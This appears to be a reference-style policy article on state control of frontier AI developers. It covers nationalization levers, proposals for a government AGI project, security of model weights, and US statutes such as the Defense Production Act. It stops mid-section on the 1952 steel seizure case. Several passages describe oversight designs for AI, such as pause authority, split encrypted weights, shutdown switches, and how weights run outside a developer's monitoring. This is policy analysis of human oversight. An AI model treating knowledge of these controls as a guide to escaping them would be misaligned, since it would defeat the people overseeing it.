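# Hard and soft nationalization of frontier AI development

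## What it means for a state to nationalize an AI company

Nationalization means that a state takes a private company or industry into public ownership. In 2009, for example, the United States took a majority stake in General Motors, which was failing. People use the word more broadly for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They apply it to anything from buying a whole company to requiring an official's approval before any new model goes on sale.

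Few companies develop frontier AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from early December 2026, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the top labs, and other lists add Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. California's law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Further training of an existing model counts towards the total. A developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year is classed as "large" and has heavier duties.

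Private investors funded the development of frontier AI models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes US companies as developing AI with very little government oversight, which is unusual for a technology with military uses. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which the US government controlled from the start and which private firms have since handled only under strict rules. The government therefore had no private nuclear weapons company to take over, but a state that nationalizes an AI company has to decide what to do about its existing owners, staff and customers.

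### Why a government might treat AGI as a security matter

The leading developers say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects AI to reach human level across a broad range of cognitive tasks if present trends continue.

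Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND put the security case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He then set out five problems. AGI might suddenly yield a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that cripples an enemy's defences in a first strike. It might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it at scale. It might guide people without expertise through making dangerous weapons. It might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right. The race to build it might itself start a conflict.

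Not all of these worries are reasons for state ownership. The prospect of a decisive weapon gives officials a reason to want the model first and to keep it from rivals. The danger that amateurs will learn to make weapons is a reason to control who may use a model, which a government can do without owning the model or the company. Fear of a race is, if anything, a reason to avoid a takeover that a rival would see as mobilization.

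The Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a notice for a talk by Mitre and his RAND colleagues, calls AGI plausible but its pace and consequences deeply uncertain. Systems short of AGI already raise questions for security officials. According to Ya Libnan, unreleased models from Anthropic found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

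### What a state would want to control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" hides the practical questions of who holds the model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. The five things that matter most are model weights, computing power, staff, release decisions and permitted uses.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. RAND (2024) calls them an AI company's crown jewels because they condense its spending on data, research and computing. By the estimates RAND cites, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a model, someone who has its weights needs only its basic design, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing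 power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent for roughly 750 words. RAND was discussing theft, but a government with a lawful copy could also run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions on use.

A copy of a model's weights becomes outdated, and a state needs computing power and staff to build the next model. Computing power is easier to seize or ration because it sits in large buildings full of chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that a government project could use so much of it that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, which would amount to a ban without any takeover of the companies. Staff are harder to secure because the state has to persuade them to stay. RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model's design in their head, and a later RAND report finds that the research insights behind a model are harder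 to protect than the weights because so many people and systems hold pieces of them.

A state that controls only a model's release can decide when outsiders may use it, but not how the developer uses it internally or which uses are permitted. Developers use new models internally, sometimes heavily, so SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use too. Developers can also restrict a model's uses by contract or by building the restriction into the model. Anthropic, for instance, ruled out two military and intelligence uses of its Claude models, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A government that wants either use needs authority over the restriction, which owning some of Anthropic's shares would not by itself provide.

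### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Suppose a state holds 20 percent of a frontier developer in nonvoting shares. It collects a fifth of any dividend and can sell the shares if it needs money, but it has no say over what the company trains, releases or refuses to sell. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Kim Sung-jae reports growing interest in publicly held nonvoting shares as a way to pass AI profits on to citizens.

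Now suppose that a state owns no shares, but a statute forbids the developer to release any model without an official's approval. Private investors still keep the profits and bear the losses. This second government has far more power over AI than the one that owns shares, even though it has paid nothing.

Statisticians have long faced the same problem, because they have to decide which companies belong in the public sector. The European Commission's *The Government Accounts*, a chapter of the EU's national accounting rules, judges control by who can appoint, veto or remove most of the board, or the few executives who really set policy. An older set of EU rules, which *Non-financial corporations (S.11)* reproduces, also recognized control through a special law or regulation that empowers the government to determine corporate policy. The official with the form comes close to that kind of control.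 A golden share falls between the two cases, since it carries a veto over named company decisions whatever its size. Kim also mentions proposals for golden shares, to be used when public safety is at stake.

Ownership still matters because a majority owner can settle questions that no statute foresaw. A state that only licenses releases cannot order the developer to train a particular model, lend out its researchers or hand over its weights without a separate power for each.

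### Hard and soft nationalization

Hard nationalization means that the state owns frontier AI development or directs it as a whole, usually through a single government project to build AGI, which the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "The Project". Soft nationalization means that the state gains growing control over private developers through separate measures, without taking them over. The distinction comes from Cheng and Katzke (2024), of the research group Convergence Analysis, who call hard nationalization "total" and define it more narrowly, as full public ownership and control.

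Definitions of hard and soft nationalization vary. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls outright ownership hard and uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Under that definition, requiring official approval for every release would not count as nationalization. Cheng and Katzke's definition better reflects actual control because it treats share purchases as only one of many soft instruments.

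They offer their model as a forecast of what the US government will do, not as a recommendation. They argue that Washington will take more control as AI grows more capable, because private American companies lead the field, their products will affect national security and the balance of power, and Washington has for decades put military and technological superiority near the top of its priorities. They expect the government to add one instrument of control at a time and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort, because a takeover would be expensive and legally difficult and would slow research.

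Cheng and Katzke sort the policy levers a government can use into thirteen families. Three cover government oversight, management and joint projects; four limit development, customers, uses and computing power; and four set rules for personnel, research secrecy, cybersecurity and the containment of models. Only one covers shareholding, and the last covers profits and taxes. The levers in each family range from mild to severe. Limits on development, for example, range from a duty to report large training runs, through government approval of each run, to a ban.

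The levers are stronger in combination, as one of their invented scenarios illustrates. In late 2029, US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous attack drones. The US government responds by requiring AI developers to staff and supply a military development partnership. It also imposes security clearances for key researchers, export controls on research, government seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. Officials now have a say over the developers' staff, publications, hardware and strategy, although nobody has bought the companies.

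The model's weak point is its claim that full ownership comes last. One early reader objected that cost and legal difficulty deter a government only while it sees AI as a normal technology, and that officials who feared superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would find a way around both. One author replied that political alarm tends to build over years, which leaves time for partial measures first.

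### Where regulation ends

Cheng and Katzke expect the boundary between regulation and nationalization to become "hazy". Many of the levers they list copy what American agencies already do to industries that nobody regards as nationalized. For example, federal inspectors work permanently at nuclear power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new medicine may go on sale.

SB 53 is clearly regulation. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it meets these duties, the developer decides for itself whether to release a model and needs no official approval. Lawmakers could go further by requiring a licence with published criteria, then letting officials refuse a licence at their discretion, then giving the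 government a board seat and priority access to the developer's chips. By Cheng and Katzke's account, soft nationalization begins somewhere along this path, but they name no threshold.

Readers also objected to the term "soft nationalization." One pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling it that, and that people who would accept some monitoring might reject it under that label. The authors agreed that the term fits many of the individual policy levers badly, especially those for monitoring and oversight. If that is right, it is more useful to track how many decisions have passed from the company to officials, and whether the company can still refuse. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence in which the state first gains visibility through reports and tests, then makes some training and releases conditional on its permission, then draws developers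 into classified and military work. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis strikes.

### The checks on whoever is in control

Whichever path a state takes, some group gains more power over very capable AI. A check is any person, body or rule outside that group that can see, delay, refuse or reverse its use of that power. Eight such checks matter for frontier AI.

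- Courts can suspend or overturn a government order, provided that someone sues and the law gives judges a standard to apply. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that no specific statute binds the US executive when it penalizes an AI company.
- The legislature grants the government its powers and its money, and can question officials about both.
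- Elections let voters remove a government, though only at intervals and only for conduct they have heard about.
- Competition between developers means that no single group holds the only advanced model, and that customers and staff can go elsewhere.
- A company's power to refuse lets it turn down a contract or insist on a use restriction.
- Employees and whistleblowers can decline work, resign or report what they have seen.
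- Independent testers can examine a model and contradict what its developer or a government claims about it.
- The press can tell the public about decisions that those in control would prefer to keep quiet.

Rules that constrain an AI company do not automatically constrain a government that takes over its decisions. SB 53 requires developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risks from their models, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. The law also lets developers redact their published documents for national security reasons.

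## A single government project to build AGI

Americans usually call a single government project to build AGI a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project its top recommendation.

People have used the term "AI Manhattan Project" for very different plans. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) define it by three features. The US government starts the project, private companies' AI resources go into it, and spending on computing reaches a share of the economy like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. A project could have all three features without the government owning any company.

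### How a government would set one up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of how such a project would begin in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid-19 for weeks, then shut the country, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects a similar shock to make the government act on AI, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Proof of Chinese spying inside the developers could also prompt it to act. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) already claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer.

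The government would then have to choose a legal form. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three options: nationalizing the existing developers, creating a separate government project, or forming a public-private partnership. Barnett and Scher add that a partnership might later turn into full nationalization if officials went from trying to keep a lead in AI to seeking a decisive advantage over other countries.

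Any form of the project would need computing power, and the quickest way to get it is to pool what companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the project four to five times as much as the largest single developer has, and would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests committing in advance to buy the next generation of chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one. Electricity supply looks manageable. The largest project Berg and Ho consider would run the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard when they wrote, and would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The gas plants due to open in 2027 could supply that much if the government gave the project priority.

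Aschenbrenner expects the core research team, a few hundred people, to move to a secure location. They need not become civil servants. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, whose engineers work on secret weapons but are paid by the company. Their lives would still change a good deal. Belfield writes that staff at secure government sites are questioned about their finances, sex lives and drug use, need prior approval to travel to conferences abroad, and sometimes must be citizens or even have been born in the country. US employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it, so a developer could not easily impose all these rules alone.

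The project must then protect its sites and its model weights. Staff often do secret work in a SCIF, a sealed, windowless room that Belfield likens to a shipping container. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of securing weights, said that an AI project would probably need more security than most SCIFs offer. It would need servers with no connection to the outside world, and investigators would have to trace the components back through the supply chain to look for back doors.

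If private companies keep training frontier models, the project is just one more competitor. A government could prevent this by outlawing rival training runs or by buying so many chips that nobody else can carry one out. Belfield prefers a gradual version of the second approach, in which chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first and, in time, perhaps only to the project. When the next generation arrives, the project passes its older chips on to licensed companies, which can build smaller models or adapt the project's own. Belfield does not call this a ban, but it would have much the same effect on a company that wanted to train frontier models.

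Finally, somebody must decide who may use the finished models. Aschenbrenner would reserve military uses for the government and let companies develop civilian ones after an initial period of danger, much as Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. Belfield suggests either letting users send requests to a model that stays on the project's computers, or giving the weights to licensed organizations in each participating country and monitoring those organizations, as inspectors now monitor nuclear power stations that receive enriched uranium.

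### Who owns, who commands and who may leave

Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalization is possible, but he expects a joint venture between the developers, the big cloud companies and the government, with the government in command. He expects the companies to join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He argues that nobody would let a chief executive or a nonprofit board control nuclear weapons, and that courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. In his view, AI developers' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Researchers on the project would accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave.

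The US-China Commission gave far less detail. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch long-term contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. That suggests private ownership under state direction, with Congress controlling the funding.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project in which the government controls development directly, perhaps through contracts that companies cannot refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this should happen and asks how to make it safer if it does. Her main proposal is that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts binding power over each training run at a new scale and each new internal use of a model. Before a model passes a checkpoint, such as the start of training or its first internal use, the technical team would have to argue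 to the board, with evidence, that going ahead is safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. She doubts that anyone can yet make such an argument for models far beyond today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

Her design would also let any member of a technical team who suspected an extreme and imminent danger stop a training run at once by telling one designated colleague. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up, with the board making the final decision. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and mentions a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same colleague, because data centres cut off from outside networks cannot have a remote off switch.

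Belfield would bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, along with the main AI and chip companies. He models the plan on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries shared the costs and a private contractor, Lockheed Martin, led the work. The US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, who would have no vote but could withdraw. Using his own judgement, Belfield scores this plan, a purely national project and a private one on seven qualities. The allied plan comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security.

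Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allied countries influence through votes. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or changing the goals that developers train into a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founding members would also hold separate parts of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The author presents the proposal as a tentative best guess.

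| Design | Who owns it | Who commands it | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Probably a joint venture of companies and government | The US government | Companies join under pressure; researchers lose some freedom to leave |
| US-China Commission | Private companies with federal contracts | The executive branch, with money from Congress | Not specified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The government, or companies under compulsory contracts | An expert board on technical safety; the president can halt a run | Staff can stop a run or file a formal dissent |
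| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies share the investment | The US government, after consultation | Allies and companies can withdraw |
| Forethought | Member countries and investors hold shares | Member countries by vote, with 52 percent for the US | Countries that train their own frontier models lose AI-related trade |

A right to withdraw restrains the US government only if it needs what the other countries would take with them. The Netherlands and Taiwan have this leverage because their companies ASML and TSMC dominate stages of chip production. In theory, the allies could combine these assets in their own project. Belfield calls that very much a second-best alternative, since the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Forethought's scheme depends less on threats, because a US government that ignored the other countries could be left without usable weights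 or working data centres.

### Comparison with the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, which Aschenbrenner estimates is about $135,000 in today's money. The full effort began only in December 1941.

After that, the Manhattan Project met few obstacles. Belfield describes a secret account that officials hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president, and a top priority rating that let the project's head, General Leslie Groves, claim scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else. The Army owned the main plants and hired companies such as DuPont to run them. Britain and Canada handed over research and some of their scientists, but had no say in decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. The scientists had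 little say either. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered the bomb's use against Japan, but that the panel's advice was not binding and many of their colleagues disagreed with it. AI Frontiers puts the peak workforce at nearly 129,000 people, including soldiers and construction workers.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, or roughly $30 billion in today's prices. Berg and Ho instead measure its spending as a share of US national income, which peaked at 0.4 percent in a single year. The same share now would be about $122 billion. NASA's spending peaked at 0.8 percent during the Apollo programme, equivalent to about $244 billion now.

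Sums like these no longer look exceptional in AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. That is around six times the Manhattan figure, and even the average per company is higher. Not all of the money goes on AI, but a budget on the Manhattan scale would not be enough on its own to put a government ahead of them. A government could also combine the companies' chips and give priority to its own power stations and building permits.

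Berg and Ho also estimate how much computation such a project could use to train a model. They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware, while the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year. If the project then ran all its chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. They do not predict that such a project will happen, and they assume ample money and political support.

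### The Genesis Mission

The closest US program to such a project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific AI models there, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

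The mission has the first of Berg and Ho's three features, since the government started it. It lacks the second, because the companies contribute technology and expertise but keep their own chips, staff and commercial models. It also lacks the third, because the department's first funding announcements ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, which as a share of the economy is a tiny fraction of what the Manhattan Project received. The order also has a different purpose, which is to speed up discoveries in fields such as fusion energy, materials and biotechnology. It gives the department no power to stop rival training runs or to decide when a company releases a model.

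The national laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which date from the Manhattan Project, could make a government AGI project easier. They already have much of what a secret AI programme would need, including guarded sites, large computers and staff with clearances, but nobody has used them that way so far. Dubach records in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the developers had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for a project like Aschenbrenner's.

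### Public ownership as a rescue

Most advocates of a government project think AI is becoming too powerful to leave with companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders instead argue for public ownership on the grounds that the companies might fail. They doubt that selling frontier models will ever be a good business. Training a model is expensive, and a newer one replaces it within months. The best models perform much alike, which keeps prices down, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

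If investors gave up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders would split each into two public bodies. The companies' research would continue in something like the existing national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Their data centres would become a locally or regionally owned utility with strictly regulated prices, like public water and electricity. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

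Schneier and Sanders's case is left-wing because it concerns who benefits from AI. They argue that public models could run without advertising, and that their developers could train them only on properly licensed data and answer to voters instead of shareholders. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers' pay would match civil service pay. Schneier and Sanders also reject AGI as a goal, calling the attempt to supplant humans fanciful and antisocial. A government that followed their plan would own two leading developers but leave the race to AGI, which Aschenbrenner wants it to win.

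Several readers of Schneier's blog were unconvinced. One thought that if the companies failed, buyers would take over what was left without public money. Another expected the current administration to use state-owned AI for authoritarian control. The plan also depends on the companies failing, which looks distant. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Schneier and Sanders value the companies chiefly for their talented researchers but invite anyone unhappy with a civil service salary to leave, so the plan risks losing those researchers.

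### Staff and tacit knowledge

The main argument of *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* is that a government can seize a data centre but cannot make a researcher think hard. The essay is by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier developer. It argues that nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model, and that much depends on the judgement of a few people and how well they work together. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and, by early 2026, had still not caught up. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, so money alone won't keep them.

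The essay describes an imaginary dispute in which the government compels Anthropic to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. Anthropic delivers the retrained model, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign within a month, and managers lose time reorganizing their teams. Investors then worry that the government may seize more, so the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government bails it out in return for board seats and adds classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

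This thought experiment assumes that unhappy staff and customers can go to a competitor. A project that absorbed every American developer would leave them few competitors to go to, although researchers could still retire, go abroad or quietly do less. Forethought suggests that international control would help with recruitment, because some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a purely national project.

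Another reply in the essay, which may be stronger, is that developers are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can resist pressure in ways that a company of 15 executives and many AI agents cannot. The government also has decades of practice at managing defence contractors. If automation goes that far, the objection weakens each year, and the government loses less by waiting than by acting now.

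### Speed

Centralization may also slow research down. The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for his partnership, became notorious for delays and overspending, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy. A single project would end the competition that has pushed American developers to improve so fast. Governments do not always take over technologies that matter to the military. They have bought steel, explosives and computers from private companies for generations.

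The main reply relies on Berg and Ho's figures. A project with several times the computing power of any one company could tolerate some waste. Berg and Ho also point out the limits of this argument. Developers have to run many smaller experiments in sequence before a huge training run, even if they have extra chips. A war over Taiwan, one of the events most likely to prompt a national project, would cut off much of the project's chip supply.

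Some supporters want a single project so that development can slow down at the right moment. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that competition pushes companies to weaken their safeguards, and that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would pull ahead. Aschenbrenner likewise wants the option to use some of America's lead to work on safety. Both arguments depend on that lead being substantial. If China is only months behind, officials will feel the same pressure to hurry that companies feel now.

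### Racing and sabotage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People favour racing because they believe the winner would gain overwhelming military power. If that is true, Katzke and Futerman reply, a rival government that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack first, and a hurried project is more likely to build something it can't control.

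Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt to frontier AI, reach a similar conclusion. They rate the risk of war as high under a US national project and medium if private companies carry on much as they do now. In their ratings, the project greatly reduces only the risk of misuse, from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of the models. They rate the risk of losing control over AI as high in both cases.

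A rival could stop the project without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres. Barnett and Scher point out that this keeps the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. The sealed, guarded site that Aschenbrenner wants would make both harder. A rival that could no longer monitor the project might decide to attack it while it still could.

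Aschenbrenner replies that private development is no safer. As long as companies cannot protect their weights, he argues, China can steal a superintelligent model and race anyway, and only a government can secure the lead that gives everyone time to be careful. This is an answer to people who would leave everything to companies, but it does little to reassure those who expect China to see the lead itself as the threat.

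Belfield and Hastings-Woodhouse propose ways to make the project less frightening to other countries. Belfield argues that it would be hard to persuade a dozen allies and companies to join a surprise attack in secret, and that a project with many partners must produce records of its training runs anyway, some of which it could show to China. Hastings-Woodhouse would set up a separate team, possibly at an Energy Department laboratory, to work out how countries could check that each other had stopped training, so that the United States could trade its lead for an agreement. These measures would reassure a rival only if it believed that the US government would accept a deal. It would have little reason to believe this if Congress had founded the programme to race to AGI, in the terms the US-China Commission proposed.

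## Legal powers for a takeover and its cost

No US statute gives the president a general power to take over an AI company. A president who wanted a project like Aschenbrenner's would have to buy the developers, persuade Congress to pass a new law, or combine powers from older laws written to deal with steel, foreign enemies and atomic bombs. The president could use these older powers to direct much of what a developer does, but none of them clearly allows the government to take ownership of the whole company.

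### Buying a company or passing a new law

The government can buy a developer only if the owners agree to sell and Congress has appropriated the money. The Government Corporation Control Act also forbids an agency to acquire a corporation to act as an arm of government unless a law specifically authorizes it. Even a friendly purchase of a whole developer would therefore probably require Congress to act, although the administration has acquired smaller stakes in companies such as Intel without a separate law for each.

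Congress could go much further by passing a new statute that creates a public AI corporation, transfers the developers' assets to it and outlaws private frontier training. It would still have to pay the owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for any taking of private property. It would also have to avoid passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without trial. A law that covered every developer above a computing threshold would be easier to defend on that point than one that took over a single company after a political quarrel.

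Two Senate texts already mention nationalization. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Officials would only propose these options, so a takeover would need a second law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft bill includes the same provisions, and the Cairo Review, which quotes the phrase from her draft, describes it as an early sign of contingency planning.

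### What the Defense Production Act permits

The statute people mention most often is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains the definitions and various other powers.

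To issue a priority order, an official attaches a rating to a contract that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A company capable of doing the work must accept the contract and, if necessary, postpone work for other customers, who cannot sue it for damages over the delay. The government pays for what it receives. If the company wilfully refuses, the maximum criminal penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but the government can also ask a court to order it to comply. Title I expressly excludes employment contracts, so it cannot force a researcher to work for the government or stay at OpenAI.

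Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and so decide who gets scarce goods, including goods the government does not buy. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as conditions on all of Title I, but the Act's wording requires them only for controlling general distribution. On that reading, an ordinary priority order would be easier to issue.

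The power to demand information is the one Washington has already used on frontier developers. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but revoking it did not remove the underlying power. Obtaining this information does not give officials the right to stop a training run.

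Funding under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is far too small to buy a frontier developer. The Title III fund may carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programmes in fiscal 2027, mostly for munitions, chemicals and minerals, and even that is only around 2 percent of OpenAI's reported valuation.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act also lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the president used this provision during the Iran war to bring munitions makers together to address bottlenecks. Frontier developers could use a similar agreement to pool chips or research, which would give a government project its industrial base without a seizure.

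The original Act had seven titles, and Title II let the government requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages and labour disputes. It has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 without restoring a requisition power.

Most of the remaining powers are temporary. The annual defence law of December 2025 extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, which the president signed on 2 September, then extended it to 11 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Either bill could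 extend the Act again, as similar bills did the last two times.

A lapse would have a limited effect. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts but could arguably keep placing rated orders under existing contracts. Four sections of the Act never expire, including those on voluntary agreements, protection from lawsuits and the review of foreign investment. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used older military procurement laws to give defence orders priority.

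Congress may also narrow the Act. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend it to September 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president willing to declare an emergency over AI could still issue them.

### Emergency economic powers and secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which there is some foreign interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could use it to cut off a developer's Chinese customers or freeze the shares of a hostile foreign investor. He can confiscate property only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part. The act mostly does not reach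 an American company with American owners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the justices would be sceptical of a president who claimed that it authorizes nationalization.

Secrecy orders are a narrower power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if publication would harm national security. An order lasts a year and officials can renew it, but the inventor can claim compensation. Orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, so they would not cover AI developers' most valuable methods, which the developers protect as trade secrets.

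The Atomic Energy Act has a much stronger rule. It defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. This data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they have never worked for the government or seen a classified document. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It abandoned the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

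A model that can produce bomb designs may fall under this rule for those outputs, which would give officials grounds to restrict the model. Research on how to train a better model is not covered by the rule. Ordinary classification does not cover it either unless the government owns the information, controls it or pays someone to produce it. To make frontier AI research secret from birth, Congress would have to write a new definition and decide which of the thousands of experiments at each company it covered.

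### The steel seizure case

If a president ignored these statutes and ordered troops or officials into OpenAI's offices, the leading precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea. He cited no statute that allowed the seizure and relied on his powers as president and commander in chief.

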